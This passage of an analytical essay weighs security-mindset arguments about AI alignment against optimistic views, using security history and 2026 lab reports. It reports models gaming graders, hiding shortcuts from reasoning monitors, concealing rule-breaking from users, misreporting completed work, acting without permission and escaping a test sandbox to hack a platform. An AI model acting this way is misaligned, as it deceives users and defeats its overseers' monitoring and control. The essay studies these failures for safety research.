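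Pope's answer is that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He doesn't say this is easy, because developers often use reward functions learned from data and don't know exactly what these functions reward. So the disagreement is partly about how often developers will reward something bad without noticing.

Pope accepts that users can be adversaries. ChatGPT in 2023 stayed within OpenAI's intended limits in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. Pope gives more weight to the fact that ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. Anyone would act badly under enough pain or starvation, yet people don't conclude that everyone is wicked, since decent people take care to avoid such situations. Pope expects that building an AI that avoids corrupting inputs will be far easier than building one that no input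 can corrupt.

This works for a system whose values are roughly right to begin with. Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI, but argues that a possible future enemy doesn't make present research a contest against one. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating a hostile intelligence, but Pope says they differ over how hard that is.

Some evidence suggests that models can misbehave without an attacker. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum report, describes an agent from an official tutorial by Google and the data-science site Kaggle. When a tool gave the agent an unexpected response, the model noted in its written reasoning that an explicit rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned about what an evaluator could see. This is one agent in one tutorial, so it doesn't show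 how common such behavior is.

Pope also argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from any older field to carry over. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance. They can train a model separately on several tasks, then add the resulting weight changes together to combine the skills, or subtract one of those changes to remove a skill. They can also stitch parts of different models together without retraining. Few things in security still work after changes like these. Coral's salt, for instance, becomes nearly useless if a programmer adds it after hashing the password instead of before.

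These striking facts concern changes that nobody chose for their harmfulness, such as swapping two neighbouring layers without searching for the most damaging swap. Coral's imaginary program also coped with practically every random input but could still fail on one that somebody had worked out. The jailbreaks Pope mentions are similar, since a network that tolerates swapped layers may still fail on a well-chosen sentence.

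One reader instead complained that Pope had changed the meaning of "security mindset". Pope uses it for the claim that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be hard or valuable, while Schneier meant a habit of noticing how things can be made to fail. That defends the habit well enough, but Yudkowsky also bases some forecasts about AI on how security projects have gone, and the objection doesn't defend those.

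Pope also jokes about a parenting book with "security mindset" in the title. Applying that mindset would be a terrible way to give a child good values. But parents have a head start because, as Pope says elsewhere in the essay, the genome influences what values a person learns through the brain's reward circuits. An AI's developers have to supply an equivalent influence themselves.

### Asking for a demonstration

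The forum author lc accuses the security industry of bad habits. The title of lc's *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* uses a security researchers' slogan that means, put politely, "show a proof of concept or go away", where a proof of concept is a working demonstration of a flaw.

According to lc, people who raise alarms have little to lose. People forget a false alarm within three years, while someone who correctly dismisses a line of attack gets little credit because everyone later finds it obvious. Nobody notices when a big company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack. The safest way to look wise is therefore to list everything that might go wrong and claim credit when half of it does, though this is harder when people ask for a demonstration.

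Another forum user thought the same had already happened in alignment. One experiment had shown a toy model acquiring an unintended goal, but the problem went away when somebody tried a more realistic version. The user said far fewer people had shared the second result, but gave no figures.

In reply, a reader distinguished two cases. If somebody tells a programmer that a program has a particular hole, the programmer can reasonably ask to see it. But if the programmer announces that the program almost certainly has no serious holes, anyone who has seen many such announcements turn out to be wrong may doubt this one without knowing where the hole is. Coral's exercise of writing down a safety-story belongs to the second case, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever says the system is safe.

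Mozilla's developers behave as this reader would want. When some Firefox crashes showed signs of memory corruption, they presumed without waiting for proof that somebody could exploit at least a few of them with enough effort. Defenders of lc replied that Mozilla can do this because security researchers have turned a great many similar crashes into attacks, and alignment researchers have no such record to draw on. But cryptographers held a conference on defending against quantum computers in 2006, when they also had little record to draw on and the demonstration they had was a machine that factored 15 into 3 and 5.

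The 2007 dispute over OpenBSD's network bug suggests a way to combine the two attitudes. The developers repaired the code on suspicion, which took little effort, and Core Security's working exploit then showed how dangerous the bug had been. Suspicion may be enough to justify a small repair, but a claim that doom is likely, or that a laboratory should give up years of progress, needs more support. Nobody should wait for a full demonstration that an AI can take over the world, obviously, but researchers can demonstrate parts of that scenario on models too weak to do much harm, and by 2026 they were doing so regularly.

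### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, whose more optimistic research programme was an early rival to MIRI's, thinks such demonstrations can teach a great deal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he agrees with much of Yudkowsky's picture, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that such systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there may be no clear warning beforehand.

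But Christiano thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt with a system that could kill everyone, but he thinks they can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Weaker systems already cheat their graders and mislead their users, so researchers can see which remedies work while mistakes are still recoverable. He worries more that nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before going ahead.

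The history of security supports Christiano's view here more than Yudkowsky's. Engineers learned most of the standard defences from systems that failed. In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral says that a smart ordinary paranoid might manage a very simple system by looking up the usual defences and using software that others have checked, but that the builders of a very novel system have to invent their own best practices. If developers reach the first dangerous AI through many small steps, it will be less novel, and they will have had years to work out some best practices.

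Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that the step that matters is from an AI that can't overpower its developers to one that can. A system that would gain by waiting has a reason to behave well until it can overpower them, so the developers can learn little from its earlier good behaviour. Progress may also not stay gradual. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* imagines AI improving predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumping to superintelligence. Anyone who hopes to use the research-capable systems to build defences would have to stop at that stage, which the commenter thinks may be difficult.

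The small failures Christiano expected have occurred, but nobody has tested whether fixes for them would still work on a system that could escape correction. Experiments on weaker models can't fully settle that question.

### A penalty that taught silence

One of these small failures comes close to an experimental test of the argument about optimisation. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

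Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

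The 61% fall measures vocabulary, so it does not by itself show a large improvement. Suppose the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The number of silent shortcuts then rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number the model discussed openly fell from 89 to 80. Somebody who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have seen slightly fewer of them and much less talk about them, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and hiding about four times as many.

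The penalty was a shallow defence, and it failed because it assumed that a model which writes less about shortcuts takes fewer of them. The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Giving them up would have lost it the marks that shortcuts earned from the grader. Training selects for whatever scores best, so it favoured taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Nobody designed this outcome, and the model didn't need to intend it.

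Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed such talk. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common anyway if they score well.

OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when researchers penalised a model for talking about cheating in its reasoning, it cheated less but didn't stop, and the talk of cheating vanished. The penalty is more tempting to use because it reduced the cheating. The danger was well known by October 2026, but such a penalty still got into a Google training run by accident. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

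However, leaving the reasoning alone doesn't make it complete. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about a quarter of the time. In Google's run, the model at first mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can use a hint without comment but may have to work out a shortcut in writing.

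Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than all current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Any safety story for that model based on reading its reasoning would have relied on an untested assumption.

### Simple measures that worked

Reading a model's reasoning is still very useful where training hasn't put pressure on that reasoning. According to Naru News's account of OpenAI's 2025 research, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model quit tests early to look as if it had passed, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. This simple measure remains effective only as long as developers don't penalize the model in training for what the monitor finds.

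Simple training measures have also done well. Researchers taught a model ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from a commercial laboratory. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also unexpectedly began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent, acting on its own over many steps. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable helped far more. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

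A sentence of permission is a very simple safety measure, but it is fairly deep by Coral's standard. It seems to stop the model from connecting cheating with being the sort of system that does harm, so the other bad behaviours don't develop and don't have to be caught one by one. The chat training took more work and was shallower, because it corrected the model only in situations like those the trainers had thought of.

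Dragan and Popa also reported that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Results like this support Pope's view that current methods can produce models with decent inclinations. They are weak evidence about stronger systems, and METR, an evaluation group, thought the low risk from Anthropic's models in 2026 was due more to their limited capabilities than to alignment training.

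A deeper approach would be to find out what makes bad behaviour more common and change that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait spread. The researchers want to replace some of the verbal arguments that dominate the subject with numbers, and to let developers treat causes instead of symptoms. In Google's accidental run, the cause was a grader that rewarded shortcuts. A developer who fixed the grader would not have needed to punish the model for talking about the shortcuts.

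### Which parts face an adversary

"Alignment" covers several tasks, some of which resemble security more than others. Google's report separates some of them, covering tests of robustness against jailbreaks in its part on misuse, and cheating and overreach in its part on loss of control.

| Problem | What brings out the flaws | What a defence has to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model, or theft of its weights | People who want to get past the safeguards | Attackers who learn from each failure |
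| Shortcuts during training | Selection for a high score | Pressure on every gap between the score and what developers want |
| A released model with bad goals | Possibly the model's own planning | A system that may understand its safeguards |
| Engineering mistakes | Chance and routine use | Ordinary wear, haste and misunderstanding |

Misuse and theft are security problems, and Pope doesn't dispute this for misuse. Safeguards tested only on known attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them, so blocking 99% of past attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard will block future ones.

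Training is an intermediate case. Gradient descent has no memory of earlier runs, so when developers fix a flaw between runs, it can't adapt to the fix as human attackers could. Within a run, though, selection can exploit a flaw as thoroughly as an attacker would, and developers can't rely on the flaw being rare. Coral's advice to remove assumptions is useful here even if Pope is right that there is no enemy.

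Mistakes such as applying a penalty to the wrong text call for code review, tests and comparison runs, which any good engineering team uses. But selection for a high score can turn an ordinary mistake into a harder problem. Google made a mistake in setting up a training run, and this selection then produced a model that hid more of its shortcuts.

The released model is the hardest case, because whether it is an adversary depends on whether training succeeded. If it has good values, there is little for its monitors to catch, but if it doesn't, it may look for ways around them. The monitors' designers have to assume this in advance, and developers call safeguards built on that assumption "AI control". A laboratory can therefore agree with Pope that giving a model good values isn't a fight against an attacker, and still have to build its monitors as Coral would, in case the training has failed.

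## Why robust systems are said to take longer and need different leaders

A laboratory that wants monitors built to Coral's standard needs extra time and people who can do the work. Yudkowsky discusses both needs in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the dialogue about Amber's drone startup. The company has raised a hundred million dollars to build "merchant drones", which would fly around countries with poor markets, buy and sell goods, and use machine learning to set their prices.

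The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a working prototype and a small pilot market. Amber says any earlier plan would turn out wrong because nobody yet knows what there will be to secure. Coral replies that every startup's business plan turns out wrong and founders need one anyway. Writing it down shows them whether their beliefs can all be true at once, which belief to test first, and which results should alarm them.

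Amber asked Mr Topaz, the head of the company, about somebody fooling the drones into handing out money. He answered that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone. Coral gives up on him because he pictures only how the system could work as he intends, never how it might fail. Amber protests that Topaz does worry, because he fears that a competitor will get to market first and misuse its position. Coral thinks that fear, which is common, has almost nothing to do with the much rarer fear that one's own machine will behave strangely.

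A commenter explained to an unsure reader that the drone company stands for an AGI laboratory. On that reading, the remark about rivals raises a difficulty for the idea of a careful project that must stay ahead, because a laboratory that hurries out of distrust for its competitors has so far shown only the common kind of fear.

### Two years, or half as long again

Amber hopes to add security in a few days by putting a password check on every service that faces the internet. Coral answers that the developers have to make everything an attacker can reach robust, along with everything those parts interact with, and everything that those interact with in turn. They also have to settle for a system that does less. Coral estimates that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, can do, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code with their process.

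Coral's minimum delay is two years or 50%, whichever is less. This adds one year to a two-year project and two years to a four-year one. A ten-year project also gets only two extra years, so the relative delay falls from 50% to 20%. Coral doesn't explain why the delay should be capped for long projects. Perhaps the cap is only meant to give a lower bound that no professional would dispute. The figure also leaves out any delay that secrecy causes.

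How much a team has to build robustly depends on the design, and one commenter on MIRI's dialogue thought Coral had got this wrong. The commenter's example was Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines. An attacker who takes over one machine can't reach the others unless there is a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that keeps them apart, so to a first approximation only the hypervisor has to be perfect.

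Another commenter replied that Qubes supports Coral's argument. The Qubes developers prioritized security before they wrote any code, gave up fast 3D graphics and some convenience for it, and had security experts in charge. Isolation also doesn't help if the attacker breaks into the program that holds the valuable data. The two comments are mostly compatible. Isolation shrinks the part of the system that has to be nearly perfect, and presumably shortens the delay, but somebody has to choose it at the start and accept the sacrifices.

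### Taking the care back out

Amber then asks whether good security practices might make a project so much cleaner that it finishes first. Coral sees no reason to single out that hypothesis, since checking takes time and OpenBSD's developers don't get through lines of code faster than Ubuntu's. Coral's main argument, though, is that a careless team with the same tools and insights can copy any fast, careful method and leave out the care.

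This is nearly right, and some invented numbers show where it bends. Suppose a project would take 24 months with no special care. One careful practice takes 2 months and saves 8 by preventing rework. Another takes 5 months and saves 1. A careful team uses both and finishes in

24 + (2 − 8) + (5 − 1) = 22 months.

A shrewd rival who cares only about speed keeps the first practice, drops the second, and finishes in 18. A rival who skips both because care seems slow takes the full 24 and finishes after the careful team.

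So no careful team can beat a rival who knows exactly which practices to skip. But the rival's lead comes only from skipping practices that take more time than they save, and it could be small. Real careless teams may also misjudge which practices those are. Coral rules that mistake out by assuming equal insights, which is a strong assumption about somebody like Mr Topaz.

Amber also asks whether ordinary bugs would stop careless engineers from finishing anything. Coral says that such teams commonly fix whatever crashes in everyday testing and then ship, already behind schedule. Rework slows a careless team only if the flaw appears before the product is finished. If a flaw appears only when somebody searches for it, the team has already won the race by the time it causes trouble.

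Coral accepts this when a failure would do little harm. Coral therefore asks whether the drones carry so little cash that the company could repay every customer after a bad day, and whether they print receipts that people check against the accounts each evening. Neither is true, so a hidden flaw could ruin the company before anyone notices.

### What a proof cost

Software engineers have measured some of this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer). Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that its C code meets their specification, and Klein (2009) broke down the effort in person-years.

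The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that suits precise reasoning, and then translated it into 8,700 lines of C. Design, prototype and translation took 2.2 person-years. A conventionally built kernel of that size would take about 4 person-years according to a standard cost model, and another team had spent about 6 on a comparable kernel called Pistachio. The careful prototype therefore seems to have saved effort, and Klein recommended the method even to teams that don't want a proof.

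The proof took about 20 more person-years. Around 9 of those went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Klein expected repeating the work on a new kernel to take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof. That total is twice the estimate for a conventional kernel.

Larger multiples have circulated. A message on the seL4 mailing list disputed a claim that development with verification costs 25 times as much as development without it. The writer suspected that somebody had drawn the figure from the total of about 25 person-years given by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. That total includes a lot of new research, so it mixes the work of inventing a method with the work of using it.

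A team of fixed size needs about twice the time to do twice the work, so Klein's estimate implies a longer delay than Coral's 50%. The delay is longer still relative to a shrewd rival, who would copy the Haskell prototype and skip the proof. That rival needs 2.2 person-years and the careful team needs 8, so the careful team takes about 3.6 times as long. This fits Coral's argument, because the fast part of the careful method is the part a careless team can copy.

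The rival would get a much worse kernel. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the code before the proof of the C code began in earnest, and the proof found another 144. Most came from simple mistakes such as typos or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Further ordinary testing would have caught some of them, but that later work would have used up part of the rival's saving.

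Changing the design also takes more work after a proof. Adding one simple system call took a day of programming and less than a week of work on the proof. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A project whose researchers are still working out what to build would often need changes of the second kind.

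seL4 had one advantage that an alignment project lacks, which is a specification. Klein acknowledged that the proof doesn't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. For an AGI, nobody has written down a "P" to prove, so seL4's numbers put a price on only the better-understood half of the job.

### When the safer tool is faster

Google's experience with Rust is more encouraging for Amber. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse the computer's memory, a common source of security holes in C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that Google's developers had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, and had fixed it before release. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. One case is too few for a precise rate, but even five flaws would put Rust's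 rate at a thousandth of the older one. The Rust code is newer, though, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

Surprisingly, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep counted only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages, so a difference in talent probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

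These figures cover review and withdrawal, but not the time it took to write the code, learn Rust or build the tools around it. Vander Stoep guessed that a marked improvement between 2023 and 2024 came from the team's growing expertise, which suggests that the early years were slower. Developers may also have picked Rust for easier jobs. Even so, the report is decent evidence against Coral's prediction that secure software will always take at least as long to write as insecure software, whatever the method. For this one class of bugs, going back to C++ would probably slow an Android developer down.

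However, a careless competitor can also use Rust to gain speed and reduce memory bugs, while skipping the security work Rust doesn't do. For example, Rust can't stop a merchant drone from paying a liar. In Android itself, memory flaws had fallen below 20% of all vulnerabilities by 2025, so most were of other kinds. Vander Stoep also wrote that security had historically meant more process, lower performance or delayed features, and presented Rust as the exception.

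The two cases illustrate the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who wanted aligned systems that can compete with unaligned ones. Christiano is betting that most alignment work can be like Rust, while Yudkowsky expects much of it to be like the seL4 proof, in which case only a project with a lead over its competitors would have time for it.

### An adviser without power

Amber then suggests that the investors appoint a Special Advisor on Robustness, who would report to the chief technology officer. Coral compares this to building a house while touching the bricks only with tweezers, because robustness comes from many unwelcome decisions, such as leaving convenient services off by default. An advisor would have to win an argument over each one and would soon run out of goodwill, while the person in charge would keep trying to bargain the requirements down.

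Coral would want a new secure operating system project to have three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, including a cofounder whom the other founders trust. Coral admits that corporate politics is slightly outside a security expert's field. Yudkowsky went further in a private memo the same month, asking for a technical lead with unlimited authority.

Such a person is also hard to find. Coral borrows what the dialogue calls the Design Paradox from Paul Graham, an investor and essayist on startups. People with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it and so can't tell whom to hire. Samsung couldn't recruit its own Steve Jobs, because it would end up with someone good at impressing an executive with no taste. Coral fears that an ordinary paranoid likewise can't tell an expert with security mindset from a sober person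 in a suit who talks about risk. In Coral's example, investors admire a founder whose system rejects over nine thousand common passwords, especially when one of them spots their own password on the slide.

Coral also warns Amber about a hollow success. Amber could soften the advice until Topaz liked it and sounded like an ally. But he would accept only advice that required little of him, and that advice wouldn't secure the drones.

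### Multiplying the odds

Amber asks Coral to help anyway, since raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral says that help multiplies the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rather than adding percentage points.

Coral puts Topaz's odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against. If a few tactful tips make them five times better, they become 200,000 to 1 against, and his chance of success rises from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%. Its odds would go from 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, to 0.882, which is a chance of 0.882/1.882.

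| Chance before | Chance after odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |

Plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds gives an S-shaped line, the logistic curve of the dialogue's title. The line is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so a fivefold improvement in the odds raises the chance of success most for projects near the middle. Topaz's project would need nine such improvements to get past even odds, while the project at 15% needs two. Coral concludes that people should give up on projects like Topaz's and put their effort into those on the steep part.

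Coral jokes that if Topaz hurries because a competitor is close behind, his chance of success could fall by a factor of ten, "from 0.0% to 0.0%". The same drop would take a project with a 15% chance down to 1.5%. Racing mostly hurts projects that had a real chance, which is why Coral doesn't want Amber's friends to fund a second drone company under another Topaz.

Coral doesn't say why help should multiply the odds, but a simple model produces a similar effect. Suppose the drones have twenty parts, all of which must be robust, and Topaz's team has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all twenty right is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. An adviser who makes one part certain only doubles that chance. A leader whose habits raise the chance for each part to 97% raises the overall chance to about 54%. If security works like this, Coral is right that it matters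 who is in charge.

But the starting figure is sensitive to the chance assumed for each part. Raising that chance from 50% to 70% makes the overall chance about one in 1,250. Coral asserts the million-to-one figure without deriving it, and a commenter asked whether Coral could really make a million such predictions and be wrong only once.

Coral has never met Topaz and concedes that Amber may have misrepresented him. If there is a 1% chance that she did and that his project really has a 15% chance of success, that possibility alone gives him a 0.15% chance, about 1,500 times Coral's figure. Amber's reasoning about her seven hidden keys went wrong in the same way, because a small chance of one big error was far larger than the very small probability she got by assuming no such error.

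Equal effort may also not multiply all odds equally. A few tips might well improve Topaz's odds fivefold because he knows nothing. A team with a 15% chance already knows those tips, and its next fivefold improvement could take years. Coral's advice to help the better project probably still holds, since the gain there is about 80,000 times larger in the table, but the real ratio must be smaller.

### Who can tell, and who can learn

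If people without security mindset can't recognise it in others, most readers can't check whether Coral or Yudkowsky has it, and any critic may lack it too. One commenter argued, as a deliberate absurdity, that Yudkowsky can't have the talent if it is innate. MIRI's predecessor set out to build AI without regard for safety, so he didn't see the danger at once. The joke counts against a strict version of the claim, though another reader pointed out that having the mindset doesn't protect anyone from every error.

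Computer security can partly avoid the need for a boss who is good at judging experts, because anyone can see a working break-in. Commenters suggested that Amber's company put a sandboxed version of its system online and pay people to break it, or that Coral keep hacking each new release until Topaz listens. But a reader replied that bug bounties often fail because companies refuse to pay for flaws that seem unimportant to the person in charge, and Topaz already finds such flaws silly. An AGI that becomes dangerous only when it is very capable may also have no safe version on which to demonstrate the full break-in.

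At least one company seems to have got past the Design Paradox by training someone to recognise security skill. A commenter described a large maker of medical equipment that decided security mattered more than before and made one of its own development managers chief of security. He had money for consultants and training, and went to hacker conferences such as DEF CON. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. The same commenter knew of another big company that tried this, but its security staff got fed up with having no political capital and left for careers elsewhere, as Coral would predict.

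Another commenter cited PayPal, which succeeded largely by fighting fraud its founders hadn't expected. Graham, whose paradox Coral uses, had advised startups in 2005 to leave heavy-duty security until later so that they could keep changing their product. The commenter who defended Coral over Qubes gave Apple's iOS as a counterexample, because it had become far more secure than they expected from a company that tends to favour the user interface over security.

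These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment on an essay. Still, Coral claims that a project like this is doomed unless someone with the full skill leads it from the start, and a few good counterexamples are enough to weaken a claim that strong. The successful firms had time to learn and could survive their losses while they did, but Yudkowsky thinks an AGI project would have neither advantage.

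### OpenAI slows down

In 2026 OpenAI openly delayed its work for the sake of safety. That summer, agents it had created broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. According to TechSpot, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for those two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended research in which models could run code or use the internet.

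Weak containment slowed OpenAI down in this case, as Amber would hope, but the delay came from OpenAI's choice to stop. A more careless company could have patched the hole and carried on, so the episode does little to weaken Coral's argument.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI also announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would test it further. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. That is much shorter than Coral's two years, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Coral was comparing whole projects from the first day and OpenAI added its checks to a model it had largely built.

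OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The company confirmed the decision not to release it in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

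Researchers inside OpenAI had raised the concerns, and the company gave up a finished product that was more capable than its last one, which Mr Topaz would not have done. This is evidence that a commercial laboratory can act on bad news without meeting Coral's demands about founders. It is weaker evidence that the laboratory can build a robust system, because OpenAI found the faults only after training the model, and a test at that stage stops only a model that fails it. Customers also dislike an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to give up the model.

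On the day the news broke, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed something closer to Coral's method. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and similar to Coral's written safety-story. OpenAI called it an aspiration. A rival in a hurry can also drop this kind of documentation.

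OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Not all of its rivals had slowed down with it. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to keep going, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman responded to this problem by proposing shared safety standards for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argued that a laboratory that pauses alone can lose ground to competitors. Under their proposal, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before taking its models past each agreed level of capability.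 A careless competitor would then have to wait too, so a careful one would no longer need Coral's "very major advantage". OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should lie or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

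## How closure and operational security are meant to protect a lead

Until every developer accepts a common standard, a careful project needs a lead and some way to keep it. Yudkowsky described what that would take in his 2017 memo, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He had often complained that no existing AGI project was worth joining, and an AI researcher had asked him what a good one would look like. His six requirements, much the same as those in MIRI's public list, were trustworthy command, research closure, strong operational security, a credible commitment to the common good, alignment mindset (security mindset plus an understanding of how AI systems think) and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals. Operational security had to stop spies from taking the code, or enough information to rebuild it within about a year.

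He graded each requirement on a rising scale, although he said he really only distinguished "adequate" from "not adequate". The grades for closure, opsec and resources bear most directly on keeping a lead.

| Grade | Closure | Opsec | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff tolerate colleagues who want to keep some ideas secret | Strangers can't wander through the building | Enough to attract more donors and good researchers |
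| Improving | An approved group inside the project keeps its work to itself | "Your little brother" can't steal anything; the group encrypts its files and signs nondisclosure agreements | Can reach a chosen goal a year or more before most of the field |
| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure and learns only what they need to know | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort | Two years ahead of anyone else |
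| Excellent | No such grade | Military-grade security | One leading project, which good researchers join instead of competing with it |

Closure depends heavily on what the staff believe. At the token grade, researchers can decline to publish a discovery, but doing so hurts their standing because somebody always objects that another laboratory will publish the same thing in six months. At the adequate grade, they can withhold it without having to win that argument. Adequate operational security requires staff to pass the kind of screening governments use for security clearances, and the AGI to run in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks. Even then, a determined government might get in.

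When two projects merge, the combined project usually ends up with the weaker of their two grades. If a project with adequate closure joins one with only improving closure, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation, and if one of them didn't screen its staff, the combined project has unscreened staff. So a small careful project can't simply merge with a large laboratory to get its resources. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closest to adequate resources in 2017 but needed more closure to keep its advantages. He also blamed Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, for having "started an openness fad and an arms race".

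### A leak in month three

Yudkowsky based his standards for closure and operational security on a forecast that the leading project would spend at least a year with an AGI it couldn't yet align well enough to use, even just to stop others from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world immediately. He therefore thought a leak of the code to the whole world would be fatal. He thought a leak to several governments or commercial spies would very probably be fatal too, because at least one would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others.

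He treated leaked ideas differently. Someone who learned the project's main ideas and the lessons from its mistakes would still have to build a system, but he expected this to take 10% of the original labour, and less time, if the copier didn't care about alignment. He doesn't explain in the memo how he got the 10%, so it's best read as a guess.

Suppose that 100 people took 40 months to build the original, or 4,000 person-months. A copier needs a tenth of that, 400 person-months, so a team of the same size finishes in four months. Now suppose that the careful project has planned 12 months of safety work, and its ideas leak three months into that work. The copier finishes in month 7, which leaves the project four more months after the leak instead of nine. If the project doesn't notice the leak, it will keep planning for the full 12 months.

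More generally, a rival that copies leaked work finishes as long after the leak as copying takes, unless it would have finished sooner without the leak. Closure determines which project finishes first only when a leak would let the rival overtake the careful project.

| Safety work left (months) | Month of leak | Copying takes (months) | Rival's finish without leak | Rival's finish with leak | Effect of the leak |
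|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4 | Month 24 | Month 7 | The project loses its lead |
| 12 | 9 | 4 | Month 24 | Month 13 | The project still finishes first |
| 12 | 3 | 10 | Month 24 | Month 13 | The project still finishes first |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | Month 24 | Month 7 | The project still finishes first |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | Month 10 | Month 7 | The rival would have won anyway |
| 12 | 3 | 0 (stolen code) | Month 24 | Month 3 | The project loses its lead |

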